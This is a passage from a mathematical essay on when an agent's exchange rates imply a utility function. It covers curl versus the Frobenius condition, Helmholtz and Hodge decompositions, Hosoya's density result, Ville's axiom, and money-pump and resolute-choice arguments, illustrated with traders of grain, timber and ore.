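gᵢ(∂gⱼ/∂xₖ − ∂gₖ/∂xⱼ) + gⱼ(∂gₖ/∂xᵢ − ∂gᵢ/∂xₖ) + gₖ(∂gᵢ/∂xⱼ − ∂gⱼ/∂xᵢ) = 0.

Some of these equations follow from the others, so it is enough to check the triples that include one particular resource with a non-zero marginal value. This is equivalent to checking that the Antonelli matrix is symmetric. The matrix has n − 1 rows and columns, so symmetry imposes (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 independent conditions: none for two resources, one for three, three for four and 36 for ten.

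### Zero curl is the wrong test

Three fields show the difference between zero curl and the Frobenius condition. The last two columns of the table give the ore left when the trader starts from (10, 10, 10) and trades ore for grain and timber at its own rates until it has 12 of each.

| Marginal values | Curl | g · curl g | Ore left, grain first | Ore left, timber first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (yz, xz, xy) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 6.94 | 6.94 |
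| (xyz, x²z, x²y) | (0, −xy, xz) | 0 | 6.94 | 6.94 |
| (y, z, x) | (−1, −1, −1) | −(x + y + z) | 6.92 | 6.00 |

The field (yz, xz, xy) is the gradient of xyz. Multiplying it by x gives (xyz, x²z, x²y), which has non-zero curl. But the two fields give the same exchange rates at every holding, so they describe the same trader, with utility function xyz. At (40, 10, 5), for instance, a load of timber is worth four sacks of grain and a tonne of ore is worth eight under both fields. For the field (y, z, x), g · curl g is negative at every positive holding, so no rescaling can make it a gradient.

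In *Using vector fields to visualise preferences and make them consistent*, MichaelA and JustinShovelain (2020) represent an agent's preferences as arrows on a map of possible situations. Each arrow points in the direction the agent would prefer to move, and its length shows how strong that preference is. They claim that the agent has a utility function if the arrows have no curl. They treat curl as a measure of inconsistency, which they say could expose the agent to exploitation, but they also ask whether curl and inconsistency might differ in some relevant way.

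Having zero curl and having a utility function are different conditions, as the field (xyz, x²z, x²y) shows. The difference is even greater in the post's main example, an agent that always wants more wealth and more security. Because there are only two quantities and both marginal values are positive, this agent has a utility function whatever the curl, provided its exchange rates are smooth.

Zero curl is the right test if the lengths of the arrows are meaningful. If marginal values measure quantities of satisfaction, a utility function must reproduce those quantities as well as their ratios, so g itself must be a gradient. Suda uses this distinction to defend Vilfredo Pareto, who required zero curl for two goods in 1892. Later economists, including George Stigler, considered this a mistake because indifference curves for two goods need no such condition. In Suda's reading, Pareto was asking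 when marginal utilities add up to the same total utility along every path, and he later stated correctly that the ordinal problem for two goods needs no condition. Even on this interpretation, nonzero curl shows only that the agent's reported intensities do not add up consistently, not that the agent will trade in circles.

Zero curl is also the right test for some agents that trade with money. Suppose z is an amount of money whose marginal value is always 1, and the trader's money prices for grain and timber, p and q, do not depend on how much money it has. Then the field is (p, q, 1), its curl is (0, 0, ∂q/∂x − ∂p/∂y), and the Frobenius condition becomes

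∂q/∂x = ∂p/∂y.

For the trader to have a utility function, if an extra load of timber raises its price for grain by two pence, an extra sack of grain must also raise its price for timber by two pence. When this holds whatever the trader holds, the utility function is the amount of money plus a function of the amounts of grain and timber.

Both assumptions about money matter. If the trader with utility xyz expresses all its values in ore, its field is (z/x, z/y, 1). The marginal value of ore is now constant, but the curl is (−1/y, 1/x, 0), because the trader will give more ore for grain and timber when it has more ore.

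### Removing the cyclic part

MichaelA and JustinShovelain suggest repairing inconsistent preferences with a *Helmholtz decomposition*, which splits a field into a gradient and a part that circulates. Keeping only the gradient would give the agent a utility function. To make the split unique, one must specify what happens at the boundary or far away. In a comment on the post, Vanessa Kosoy proposes choosing the function whose gradient has the smallest total squared distance from the original field.

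This procedure can change preferences that were already consistent. For example, the trader with marginal values (y, 2x) has the utility function xy². For holdings within five units of (10, 10), the closest gradient to the trader's field is (1.5y − 5, 1.5x + 5). At (10, 14), the trader originally valued a load of timber at 20/14, or 1.43 sacks of grain, but the procedure changes this to 20/16, or 1.25 sacks. If the same trader's marginal values had been written as (y², 2xy), the field would already have been a gradient, and the procedure would not have changed it. The result therefore depends on a choice of scale that doesn't affect what the trader does.

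The problem disappears when the arrows have a common unit. Suppose a trader would pay three coins to exchange holding A for B, two to exchange B for C, and one to exchange C for A. The *Hodge decomposition*, which applies the same idea to networks, splits each payment into a difference in value (the gradient part) and a circulating part. Here B and C are each worth one coin more than A, and the circulating part is two coins on every exchange. The gradient part is the best consistent summary of the payments in the least-squares sense, but it need not be what the trader wants. In another comment on the post, Linda Linsefors doubts that circulation should always be removed. She argues that if the points on the map are states of the world, it is perfectly valid to want to move along a circle.

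### How demanding the condition is

To show how strong the condition is, Hosoya considers all locally Lipschitz fields whose marginal values are never negative and add up to 1. With two resources, every such field has a utility function, but with three or more, the fields that have one are *nowhere dense*. This means that every neighbourhood of every field contains a smaller neighbourhood with none of them in it. The result holds under any definition of closeness for which gradually mixing one field with another changes the field continuously.

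For example, adding 1 per cent of the field (y, z, x) to (yz, xz, xy) gives

(yz + 0.01y, xz + 0.01z, xy + 0.01x).

At (40, 10, 5), this lowers the value of a load of timber only from 4 sacks of grain to 3.993. But g · curl g is now negative at every positive holding, and a utility function requires it to be zero, so the trader has none, even locally. Hosoya could not prove a similar result for his other axiom, which requires the trader to favour mixtures, because that axiom corresponds to an inequality on the Antonelli matrix, which can still hold after a small change.

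This makes it hard to justify assuming a utility function from smoothness alone. A measurement with a margin of error also could not show that a trader satisfies the condition exactly, because some fields within the margin would violate it.

The result does not show that agents with utility functions are rare, because "nowhere dense" is not a probability and agents' exchange rates are not drawn at random from all possible fields. An agent that calculates its rates from an objective satisfies the condition automatically. An agent also satisfies it if its marginal value for each resource depends only on its stock of that resource, as with the trader whose marginal values are (4/x, 3/y, 3/z), because every term in the curl is then zero. An agent that learned separate rules of thumb for valuing each resource has no comparable reason to satisfy it. Hosoya says we should not reject an assumption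 just because it is strong, only recognise its strength when we model people as utility maximisers.

The result also doesn't show how badly a typical agent violates the condition. If the trader with the 1 per cent mixture starts from (10, 10, 10) and buys two units each of grain and timber, the order of purchases changes its remaining ore by about 0.7 kilograms. For the trader with the field (y, z, x), the difference was 0.92 tonnes. Hosoya proves that small changes in a field cause only small changes in the comparisons he derives from it. A utility function can therefore be a good approximation for an agent that doesn't strictly have one, at least over moderate ranges of holdings.

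Agents made up of several decision-makers are one plausible source of larger violations. Chiappori and Ekeland study economic groups, such as households, whose behaviour combines the gradients of several utility functions. They use a theorem of Johann Pfaff to determine the smallest number of gradients needed. For three resources, two are always enough locally. Near (10, 10, 10), for instance, the field (y, z, x) is the combination

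y ∇(x + z ln(y/5)) + (x − y ln(y/5)) ∇z.

This could describe a household of two. One member has the utility function x + z ln(y/5), and the other cares only about ore. Each member ranks holdings consistently, and both weights are positive near this holding. But the household has no utility function, because the weights change with its stocks. If the weights were constant, the weighted sum of the members' utilities would be a utility function for the household. Pfaff's theorem doesn't guarantee that the weights are positive or that each function increases with every resource, so not every such combination can be interpreted as a household.

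### From each neighbourhood to the whole space

The classical Frobenius theorem guarantees a solution only near each holding. Border (2003), in *The “Integrability Problem”*, points out that economists want one utility function for the whole range of choices. Leonid Hurwicz and Hirofumi Uzawa obtain one from a consumer's purchases by also limiting how sharply those purchases respond to income.

For holdings with positive amounts of every resource, Hosoya needs no further condition. His procedure for comparing two holdings takes the trader from any holding x to some multiple of a reference holding v, and that multiple serves as the utility of x. The trader always reaches a multiple of v because trading within the set of mixtures of x and v is a two-resource problem. The Frobenius condition ensures that the results from different sets of mixtures fit together into indifference surfaces. Since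 a locally Lipschitz field can have kinks, Hosoya requires the condition only *almost everywhere*, meaning that the exceptions have zero total volume.

The resulting utility function is at least as smooth as the field g, but not necessarily one grade smoother. Debreu claimed in 1972 that it was one grade smoother, which is plausible because its gradient is proportional to g. In his 1976 corrigendum, he acknowledged that a continuously differentiable field may have no twice continuously differentiable utility function.

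Chiappori and Ekeland note that zero curl guarantees a gradient only if the space has no hole of the relevant kind. An example from MichaelA and JustinShovelain, who use it for another purpose, illustrates why. Alice prefers car A to car B, B to C, C to D, and D to A. When the cars are placed on a map by weight and sportiness, her preferences form a ring of arrows. If the position (x, y) is measured from the centre of the ring, the field (−y, x) has arrows like these, and its curl is 2 everywhere. Dividing this field by x² + y² makes the curl zero everywhere except at the centre, where the field is undefined. The division doesn't change the direction of any arrow, so Alice's preferences still go round in a circle.

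Alice does not always want more weight and more sportiness. With three resources, a hole can cause the same trouble even for a trader that always wants more of everything. Let

D = (x − y)² + (y − z)² + (z − x)²,

and suppose the trader can never hold nearly equal amounts of all three resources, so that D is always greater than 6. This removes a tube around the line of balanced holdings. Let its marginal values be

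(1 + 3(z − y)/D, 1 + 3(x − z)/D, 1 + 3(y − x)/D).

All three are positive and smooth at every permitted holding, and the curl is zero. The trader therefore has a utility function near each permitted holding. Yet it would gladly make these six exchanges, gradually swapping five units of one resource for five of another each time:

(15, 10, 5) → (10, 15, 5) → (5, 15, 10) → (5, 10, 15) → (10, 5, 15) → (15, 5, 10) → (15, 10, 5).

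At (15, 10, 5) the marginal values are (0.9, 1.2, 0.9), so swapping grain for timber one for one is a gain. Every other small trade around the loop is also a gain. This violates Ville's axiom, the condition that no closed path of trades is an improvement at every step. The local utility functions can't be joined into one, because a single function would have to assign the starting point a higher utility after each circuit around the tube. If the trader could also hold balanced amounts, with smooth and positive marginal values there too, the Frobenius condition would have to fail somewhere inside the tube.

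## Loops of trades in which every step looks like a gain

The Frobenius condition concerns derivatives of the trader's marginal values, which nobody can observe in a single trade. In 1946 the mathematician Jean Ville proposed a condition on the trades themselves. Take a closed path through the space of holdings, made of finitely many smooth pieces, and let h(t) be the trader's holding at time t. The path is a *Ville curve* if

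g(h(t)) · h′(t) > 0

everywhere except possibly at its corners, where the direction h′(t) is undefined. Since h′(t) is the small trade the trader is making at time t, a trader following a Ville curve regards every small trade as a gain and still ends up where it started. *Ville's axiom* requires that no such curve exists.

Ville's paper appeared in English as *The Existence-Conditions of a Total Utility Function* (Ville and Newman, 1951). According to *Houthakker and Ville's contributions to demand theory*, Ville found a general one-page solution to the integrability problem for a consumer's purchases before the economist Hendrik Houthakker did, but later writers largely ignored it. Hurwicz and Richter (1979) treated Ville's axiom more fully in *Ville Axioms and Consumer Theory* and proved that it is equivalent to the symmetry of the Antonelli matrix. They preferred the axiom because, unlike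 symmetry, it has an obvious behavioural meaning.

Hosoya proves the link to utility without using the Frobenius condition. He assumes that the trader can hold any positive amounts of the resources, that the field g is locally Lipschitz, and that the marginal values are never negative and never all zero. Then g satisfies Ville's axiom if and only if some utility function increases when the trader gets more of everything and has smooth indifference surfaces that are perpendicular to g at every holding.

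One direction takes two lines. If ∇u = λg with λ positive, then along a Ville curve

du/dt = ∇u · h′(t) = λ g · h′(t) > 0.

So u rises all the way round, which is impossible because the path ends at the holding where it began.

The axiom guarantees a utility function, but Hurwicz and Richter show that it does not imply even the weak axiom of revealed preference, a basic consistency condition on purchases. In an example of Hosoya's with two resources, a trader with marginal values (x, y) has the utility function (x² + y²)/2, so it never trades in a loop. At (1, 1) its exchange rate is one for one. If the market's rate is also one for one, no small trade looks like a gain, but (1, 1) is the worst of all the holdings the trader could reach at that rate.

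### Building a loop when there is no utility function

The other direction of the theorem requires finding a Ville curve for any field that has no utility function. Without a utility function, the comparisons that Hosoya derives from the field are not transitive. One can then find holdings A, B and C such that A is as good as B and B is as good as C, but C is better than A. The loop is built as follows:

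1. Because C is better than A, some larger multiple of A is exactly as good as C. Call it A*.
2. The trader can go from A* to C, from C to B, and from B to A, always at its own rates. It has made no trade that it regards as a loss, but it now has less of everything.
3. Improve the terms slightly, so that every small trade is a gain. If the improvement is small enough, the trader arrives slightly above A but still below A*.
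4. Give the trader the difference. More of everything is also a gain, so the path back to A* closes the loop.

The earlier trader with the field (y, z, x) illustrates step 2. It can trade at its own rates from (12, 12, 6.92) to (10, 10, 10) by selling timber and then grain. If it then buys them back in the same order, timber first, it ends up at (12, 12, 6.00), having lost 0.92 tonnes of ore.

Samuelson described a consumer like this in 1950 and called it "easily cheated". This consumer considers one bundle as good as a second, the second as good as a third, and the third as good as a smaller version of the first. Because it is indifferent to each exchange, it accepts all three and ends up with less. But an indifferent consumer could just as well refuse. Step 3 instead gives the trader a positive reason to accept every trade.

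### Three trades that lead back to the start

Suppose the trader with the field (y, z, x) has (11, 10, 9), and a merchant offers it three trades in turn. In every trade, the trader gets two units of one resource in exchange for one unit of each of the other two.

| Holding | Marginal values | Gives | Receives | Value at starting rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (11, 10, 9) | (10, 9, 11) | 1 grain, 1 timber | 2 ore | 22 − 19 = 3 |
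| (10, 9, 11) | (9, 11, 10) | 1 grain, 1 ore | 2 timber | 22 − 19 = 3 |
| (9, 11, 10) | (11, 10, 9) | 1 timber, 1 ore | 2 grain | 22 − 19 = 3 |

After the third trade the trader has (11, 10, 9) again. The figure of 3 overstates each trade's value, because the trader's rates change as it trades. If the merchant delivers the trade gradually, the rate of gain falls steadily from 3 at the start to zero at the end. The average is 1.5, so each trade is worth 1.5 in total. The next trade starts at 3 again. Since the rate of gain is zero only at the corners, the triangle is a Ville curve.

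Now suppose the merchant charges a fee by handing over 1.9 units each time instead of 2. At the trader's rates at the start of each trade, the three trades are worth 1.9, 1.71 and 1.81 to it. They are still worth 0.5, 0.31 and 0.41 after allowing for the changes in its rates, so the trader accepts all three. It finishes with (10.9, 9.9, 8.9), a tenth of a unit less of everything.

A money pump is a series of trades that each look like a gain but together leave the agent with what it started with and less money. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells a 1955 example in which a dean has offered someone a full professorship at $5,000. The candidate pays a $20 bribe to switch to an assistant professorship at $6,000 because the salary is much higher. The candidate then pays another $20 to switch to an associate professorship at $5,500, which has more prestige for slightly less money,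 and a third $20 to return to the original offer for the same reason, ending up $60 poorer.

The merchant can do better by following a circle instead of a triangle. Consider a circle of radius r around (10, 10, 10), on the plane where the trader's total stock is always 30 units. The marginal values (y, z, x) are the trader's holdings shifted by one place. On this plane, the shift turns the arrow from the centre to the trader's holding by 120 degrees. The direction of travel is at 90 degrees to that arrow, so it is only 30 degrees from the direction in which the trader gains fastest. Each unit of distance is therefore worth (√3/2)r, and a full circuit of length 2πr is worth

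√3 · π · r².

The circle through the three holdings in the table has radius √2, and one circuit of it is worth about 10.9, compared with 4.5 for the triangle. If the merchant takes almost all of this gain as a fee, in equal amounts of each resource, the trader loses about 0.37 units of each in the first circuit. After 13 circuits, the trader's holdings have fallen from (11, 10, 9) to about (3.4, 2.4, 1.4), even though every small trade was a slight gain at the trader's own rates.

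### Gain grows with area, cost with length

Those calculations did not include the cost of trading. On a circle of radius r, each resource falls by about 1.63r from its highest point to its lowest, so the trader hands over about 4.9r units in total on each circuit. Suppose handing over a unit costs 0.5, measured on the same scale as the marginal values. This is 5 per cent of what a unit is worth to the trader at (10, 10, 10).

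| Radius | Gain from one circuit | Cost of trading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1.36 | 1.22 |
| 1 | 5.44 | 2.45 |
| 2 | 21.77 | 4.90 |

Doubling the radius doubles the cost but quadruples the gain. Loops with a radius below about 0.45 are not worth anyone's trouble, even though the trader's preferences are badly inconsistent. (Writing the marginal values on a different scale would change the totals, but every step would still be a gain.)

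When the inconsistency is slight, small trading costs make larger loops unprofitable too. The field that mixes 1 per cent of (y, z, x) into (yz, xz, xy) also violates Ville's axiom, but a loop of radius one around (10, 10, 10), bent to keep xyz constant, yields only about half a kilogram of ore. Trading costs of just over 0.01 per cent of the value handed over would cancel that gain, compared with about 11 per cent for the field (y, z, x). A wider loop would earn more, but the trader would have to exchange much more of its stock.

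Exploitation therefore creates pressure to remove large inconsistencies but not small ones. If merchants who know a trader well can find no profitable loop, this is evidence that some utility function describes the trader closely over the holdings they tried, but not that one describes it exactly.

### Who chooses the trades

All three trades in the table are one for one, so the merchant doesn't need to vary its prices. Hosoya leaves open whether every field that violates Ville's axiom has a loop at fixed prices, but the field (y, z, x) has one.

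Even so, the trader wouldn't go round this loop if it could choose its own trades at those prices. At (11, 10, 9) its best move is to swap timber for ore, which takes it closer to (10, 10, 10). If it always makes the trade that brings the fastest gain, it spirals in towards that point, and the remaining distance falls by 97 per cent with each turn. It soon comes to rest there, where its rates match the prices. The pump works only if the merchant controls which trades are on offer and knows the trader's rates well enough to pick trades it will accept.

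The loop also depends on the trader forgetting. Suppose the trader remembers its past holdings and refuses any trade that would leave it with less of everything than it once had. When the merchant charges its fee, this trader accepts two trades, reaches (9, 10.9, 9.9), and refuses the third. But the merchant can get round this rule by giving 2.01 sacks of grain in the last trade instead of 1.9. The trader ends up with (11.01, 9.9, 8.9), which is slightly more grain than it began with and a tenth of a unit less of both timber and ore. It would have to remember its old exchange rates as well as its old holdings to see that this is a bad bargain.

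### Looking ahead

Gustafsson agrees that the usual money pump is unconvincing. It works on an agent that treats each choice as its last. But an exploiter who knows more than the agent can take advantage of it even when its preferences are reasonable, so Gustafsson argues that a money pump shows irrationality only if the agent knows the whole sequence of offers in advance.

An agent that knows the sequence of trades can avoid the usual pump by reasoning backwards from the end. The three holdings in the table are grain-heavy (11, 10, 9), ore-heavy (10, 9, 11) and timber-heavy (9, 11, 10). The trader prefers ore-heavy to grain-heavy, timber-heavy to ore-heavy, and grain-heavy to timber-heavy. It would make the last of these trades even for a fee of 0.02 units of each resource. Suppose it starts with the grain-heavy holding, and the merchant will offer the three trades in order, charging this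 fee on the last. The trader can predict that if it has the timber-heavy holding, it will pay to return to grain-heavy. Accepting the second trade would therefore leave it with the grain-heavy holding minus the fee, which is worse than keeping ore-heavy. So it accepts the first trade, refuses the second, and keeps the ore-heavy holding without paying a fee.

The *Upfront Money Pump*, which Gustafsson developed with Wlodek Rabinowicz, exploits the trader's foresight. The merchant announces these offers to a trader with the grain-heavy holding, and stops as soon as it accepts one:

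1. Pay the fee now, and keep the rest of the grain-heavy holding.
2. If the trader refuses, it can swap its holding for timber-heavy.
3. If it refuses again, it can swap its holding for ore-heavy, or keep what it has.

At the last offer, the trader would choose ore-heavy over grain-heavy. It can foresee this, so at the second offer it is in effect choosing between timber-heavy and ore-heavy, and it would take timber-heavy. At the first offer, it is therefore choosing between timber-heavy and its present holding minus the fee. It prefers the latter, so it pays the fee, although it could have kept everything by refusing all three offers.

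Reasoning backwards is controversial because it can require agents to trust that they will choose rationally even after they have chosen irrationally. Here, every choice that the reasoning recommends ends the trading, so the trader only has to trust itself at points it could reach without a mistake. If its preferences also stay the same when the same small bonus is added to every option, a longer series of offers can raise the fee as high as the merchant likes. Gustafsson describes a version that costs the trader more than a million dollars.

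Arif Ahmed proposes that agents with cyclic preferences could protect themselves by *self-regulation*, which means avoiding, where possible, any option that might lead to an outcome they would not have picked from the full list at the start. Holding grain-heavy after paying the fee is such an outcome, because the trader prefers grain-heavy without the fee both to this and to everything they like less than this. A self-regulating trader therefore refuses the first offer. Gustafsson replies that the backward reasoning still shows this refusal to be irrational. Ahmed answers that such agents avoid exploitation, which Gustafsson dismisses as irrelevant to whether cyclic preferences are rational. He is right about that, but Ahmed's answer bears directly on whether traders without utility functions will lose their resources.

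### Keeping to a plan

Another defence is *resolute choice*, which means adopting a plan and following it. A resolute trader facing the Upfront Money Pump plans to refuse all three offers, does so, and keeps (11, 10, 9). The difficulty is that, at the third offer, it would rather have the ore-heavy holding. Defenders of resolute choice give different reasons why it should still refuse, and Gustafsson replies to each.

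David Gauthier holds that the trader should follow the plan even against its present preference, because it has done better with the plan than it would have done without one. Gustafsson objects that this reason no longer applies by the third offer. The plan protected the trader from paying the fee or ending up with timber-heavy, and by then neither can happen. If the trader's preference for ore-heavy already reflects everything it cares about, he thinks it has no reason left to refuse the offer.

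Edward McClennen suggests that adopting a plan changes the agent's preferences, so that it really wants to keep grain-heavy when the third offer comes. Gustafsson thinks this concedes his case, since the trader escapes only by giving up its cyclic preferences. He takes the same view of experiments in which people do not let themselves be pumped indefinitely. If they revised their preferences to stop the losses, they responded as he argues they should.

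The trader might also make it impossible to deviate from its plan, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. But binding itself is an extra option at the start, which the merchant did not offer. Gustafsson points out that this option could have drawbacks serious enough to make it unattractive.

Mark Machina and, in later work, McClennen allow the agent to care about how it reached an outcome. The trader might prefer the timber-heavy holding to a reduced grain-heavy one *that it could have kept whole*, even though it prefers the reduced holding when history is left out. Machina supports this with the example of a mother who has one treat for two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about who gets it but would rather toss a coin than choose. When the coin lands in Abigail's favour, she wants Abigail to have the treat and does not want to toss again. Her preference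 seems reasonable, even though it depends on a toss that is already over.

Gustafsson accepts the mother's preference but explains it by fairness, which is part of the outcome itself. He argues that a fee the trader could once have avoided is a sunk cost, and that it is irrational to care about sunk costs for their own sake. This is plausible, but it depends on a judgment about what an agent may reasonably care about, and Gustafsson acknowledges that this departs from a purely formal theory of decision. Without some limit on what an agent may reasonably care about, an agent could excuse any sequence of choices by describing the outcomes in enough detail.

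These replies make a good case that cyclic preferences are a defect in an agent that reasons perfectly and cares only about what it ends up with. They give less reason to expect that agents will come to have utility functions. A resolute trader keeps its stock whether or not its resolve is rational, so a trader that is repeatedly exploited could just as easily learn to keep to plans as to make its exchange rates consistent. The trades it accepts would then depend on its plans as well as on what it holds.

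### Trading anywhere without loss

The trader's stock can grow if it goes round the same circuits in the opposite direction. If the trader with the field (y, z, x) does this at exactly its own rates, the first circuit takes it from (11, 10, 9) to about (11.36, 10.36, 9.36), and after 41 circuits it has about (21, 20, 19). It can also change the mix of its goods by ordinary trades at its own rates. By combining the two, it can get from any positive holding to any other using only trades that it regards as neither a gain nor a loss.

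The trader's own rates therefore make it implicitly indifferent between all holdings, even though it always prefers more of everything. If it had a utility function, trading at those rates would keep it on one indifference surface, but this trader has no such surfaces.

The trader counted each step from (11, 10, 9) to (3.4, 2.4, 1.4) as an improvement, and its exchange rates alone don't determine whether a direct comparison of the start and end should outweigh those steps. This is a difficulty for the argument from exploitation, in which the overall move counts as an obvious loss.

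Whether such a loop leaves the trader worse off may depend on what the resources are for. A trader with more of every resource can discard the excess and do anything it could have done with less, but the reverse is not true. If it needs grain, timber and ore for anything beyond trading, the smaller holding is worse, whichever trades led to it. That gives the trader a reason to change its exchange rates but doesn't determine the new ones. The losses would end if it adopted the rates of the utility function xyz, or of any other utility function that increases with every resource.

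The Frobenius condition can also fail in only one region of the space of holdings. Indifference surfaces that never enter that region keep their order, and the trader can't move from one to another by trading at its own rates. Surfaces that do enter the region are joined, because the trader can go in along one and come out along another. A trader that stays on surfaces well away from the region behaves exactly like one with a utility function.

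## What changes when resources do not last or history matters

A loop of trades is evidence of inconsistency only if the trader is back where it began. Suppose a family buys a boat in spring for 60 sacks of grain and sells it in autumn for 50, and is happy with both trades. It ends up with what it owned in spring minus ten sacks, as it would after a money pump. But it also had the use of the boat all summer, so the trades don't show that its preferences are inconsistent.

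Two assumptions ruled out such an excuse for the loops in grain, timber and ore. The first was that the resources lasted, so reversing every trade restored the original holding. The second was that only the current holding mattered, so the same amounts always came with the same exchange rates, and the trader gained nothing from what it held along the way. Hosoya's theorem linking Ville's axiom to a utility function relies on the second assumption, because its marginal values, g(x), depend only on present holdings.

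### Volterra's objection and Pareto's answer

Economists first argued about this in 1906, when Pareto published a manual that based the theory of the consumer on indifference curves. The mathematician Vito Volterra reviewed it in *L'economia matematica ed il nuovo manuale del prof. Pareto* (1906). He admired Pareto for admitting that he had once been wrong to think that observing economic equilibrium would generally reveal the value of *ophelimity*, Pareto's word for utility.

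Volterra described indifference in terms of possession. Possessing slightly different amounts of two goods is equivalent to possessing the original amounts if the changes, weighted by their marginal values, add up to zero. He observed that a multiplier that turns this sum into the change in a function always exists for two goods but may not for three or more. He mildly criticised the manual for passing over this step too quickly. He noted that Pareto had examined the question in an earlier article, using closed cycles like those in the study of energy, and that the difficulty disappears in the case Pareto emphasised, where the marginal value of each good depends only on the amount of that good.

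Pareto accepted the point and replied that, where no such function exists, a person's satisfaction may depend on the order in which they consume things. Suppose a diner gets one unit of pleasure from each bowl of soup. A bread roll gives one unit, plus one more for every bowl already eaten. Two bowls followed by two rolls give 2 + 3 + 3 = 8 units, but two rolls followed by two bowls give only 4.

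Pareto also claimed that an order effect of this kind makes utility measurable. He argued that if total utility depends on the order of consumption but marginal utilities depend only on the amounts consumed so far, the utility scale is fixed except for its zero and unit. Scapparone (2009), in *Order of consumption and measurability of utility*, finds that Pareto's 1906 proof fails because it tacitly assumes that order makes no difference. Pareto's 1909 proof is correct but incomplete.

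The diner example shows why the claim is plausible. Suppose F(U) ranks all meals in the same order as total pleasure U. The marginal pleasures of F(U) are those of U multiplied by F′(U). After two bowls and two rolls, U can be anything from 4 to 8, depending on how the diner alternated between them. For the new marginal pleasures to depend only on the amounts eaten, F′ must be constant over that range. The ranges for different meals overlap, so F′ is constant everywhere, and F can change only the zero and unit of the pleasure scale.

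This part of Pareto's answer still holds, but it concerns an agent that compares sequences of consumption and doesn't explain why exchange rates between holdings might have no utility function. If the diner's rolls and bowls were lasting possessions, r and s, with marginal values (1 + s, 1), the function r + ln(1 + s) would rank every holding, even though the sums along different paths still disagree. Suda's distinction between adding up satisfaction and ranking holdings applies here too. McCauley overlooks it in *The Futility of Utility* when he argues that utility is more like heat than energy because adding up prices along different paths gives different totals. Even when the totals differ, a multiple of the prices may be the gradient of a function that ranks holdings.

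Conversely, the trader with the field (y, z, x) consumed nothing when it bought grain and timber in different orders. The order changed how much ore it had left but not how much it enjoyed the same holding, so Pareto's order of consumption cannot explain the difference. Hosoya reads Samuelson's 1950 paper as implicitly criticising the link Pareto drew, though he also sees Pareto's "open cycles" as similar to Ville curves.

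### Three ways of not being back at the start

*Two faces of the same Georgescu-Roegen* (Oliveira and Portella, 2017) cites work by the historian of economics D. Wade Hands showing that economists for decades used "integrability" to cover the order of consumption, path dependence and whether people have well-ordered preferences at all. After 1950, the term gradually came to mean a mathematical restriction on demand.

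The simplest way a resource can fail to last is by decaying. Suppose grain loses 5 per cent a month to damp and mice, while timber keeps. A trader that starts with 40 sacks of grain and does nothing has 38 a month later. If it instead swaps 20 sacks for timber, waits a month, and reverses the swap at the same rate, it has 39. The second trade undoes the first, but the trader still ends up a sack better off than if it had done nothing. An observer who expects reversed trades to have no effect will misread this trader's behaviour, however consistent its preferences are.

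Habits are harder to see because they change the trader rather than its stock. Suppose a household values a load of timber at three sacks of grain, but at five once it gets used to a warm house. A merchant can buy timber from the household for just over three sacks a load when the habit has faded, and sell it back for just under five when the habit returns. The household loses almost two sacks a load each cycle. Whether the merchant has exploited it depends on what the warmth was worth and whether the household wanted the habit, and we can't learn either from the household's exchange rates between grain and timber.

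Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, an economist who wrote on choice from the 1930s onwards, thought that this kind of change was normal. Oliveira and Portella explain that, in his view, a consumer's experiences on the way to a holding affect how much they value it. He compared the chooser in standard theory to a bird that surveys a whole field and dives to the best spot. He suspected that people are more like a worm, which picks a direction from wherever it is and moves along it. An exchange-rate field describes a worm whose direction depends only on where it is, so it leaves out the effect of past experiences that Georgescu-Roegen had in mind.

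He also concluded that even when there are surfaces that fit the consumer's exchange rates, they need not be indifference surfaces, because the consumer may not be indifferent between two distant points on the same surface. That is right if the consumer can compare distant holdings directly. An agent that only responds to the next small offer makes no such comparison, so this conflict cannot arise.

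Learning can also produce an apparent loss. Suppose a tonne of untested ore is equally likely to be rich, and worth 12 sacks of grain to the trader, or poor, and worth 2. It is worth 7 sacks on average, so the trader buys it for 6. The ore turns out to be poor, and the trader sells it back for 2. The trader now has four fewer sacks and has gained only the knowledge that the ore was poor, but both decisions were sensible when they were made.

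Repeating the offers helps to tell these cases apart. The trader who bought poor ore won't buy it again, but one whose rates violate Ville's axiom will repeat the loop of trades. The test is imperfect because a household whose habits come and go will also repeat its trades, and people make mistakes even about familiar things. Georgescu-Roegen argued that the chance of choosing the less preferred of two goods falls as someone gains experience of them but never reaches zero.

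### The cost of adding the missing variable

The usual fix is to describe the trader's situation more fully. Grain in May and grain in June become different resources, and the household's state includes its habit as well as its grain and timber. Buying timber while it has the habit and selling timber while it doesn't then happen in different states, so the two trades no longer form a loop.

With two resources, this repair has a drawback. Suppose a carpenter has x sacks of grain, y loads of timber and skill level z, with marginal values for grain and timber of (y, z), so timber is worth more to the carpenter as skill rises. At each skill level, the function x + z ln y fits the carpenter's exchange rates, as the two-resource guarantee implies. The same formula also serves as a utility function for all three variables if skill only shifts these rates and the carpenter never gives up anything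 to gain skill.

But suppose the carpenter will also trade for training, and a small improvement in skill has a marginal value of x. Its field is now (y, z, x), the standard example with skill in place of ore, and no utility function fits it. The carpenter is consistent about grain and timber at every level of skill, so the problem comes from how it values changes in skill. Because the carpenter cannot hand its skill back, a merchant may be unable to exploit the lack of a utility function.

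So a third variable ends the guarantee only if it has exchange rates of its own. The number of such variables grows quickly. Tracking two resources over five months means ten dated resources, and so 36 conditions.

A fuller description of a trader's state also rules out less behaviour. If the state includes the trader's whole history, the trader never returns to an earlier state, so no loop of trades can show that it isn't maximising utility. A fuller description is therefore useful only if we can identify the added variables independently of the trades they are supposed to explain.

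### A market with hidden state

Sometimes the missing variable is inside the agent, where an outsider can't see it. Consider a market of two traders who together have ten sacks of grain and ten loads of timber. With equal amounts of each, trader A values grain and timber 2 to 1, and trader B values them 1 to 2. Their utility functions are

u_A = 2 ln x + ln y and u_B = ln x + 2 ln y.

They trade with each other until their exchange rates agree, and then they deal with the outside world at that common rate.

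| A's holding (grain, timber) | B's holding | Timber the market will swap for a sack of grain |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 10) | nothing | 2 loads |
| (6.67, 3.33) | (3.33, 6.67) | 1 load |
| nothing | (10, 10) | 0.5 loads |

The total is (10, 10) in every row, but the exchange rate varies by a factor of four. If the totals are X sacks and Y loads, and A owns a share s of the combined wealth at the market's own rate, a sack of grain is worth

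(1 + s)/(2 − s) · Y/X

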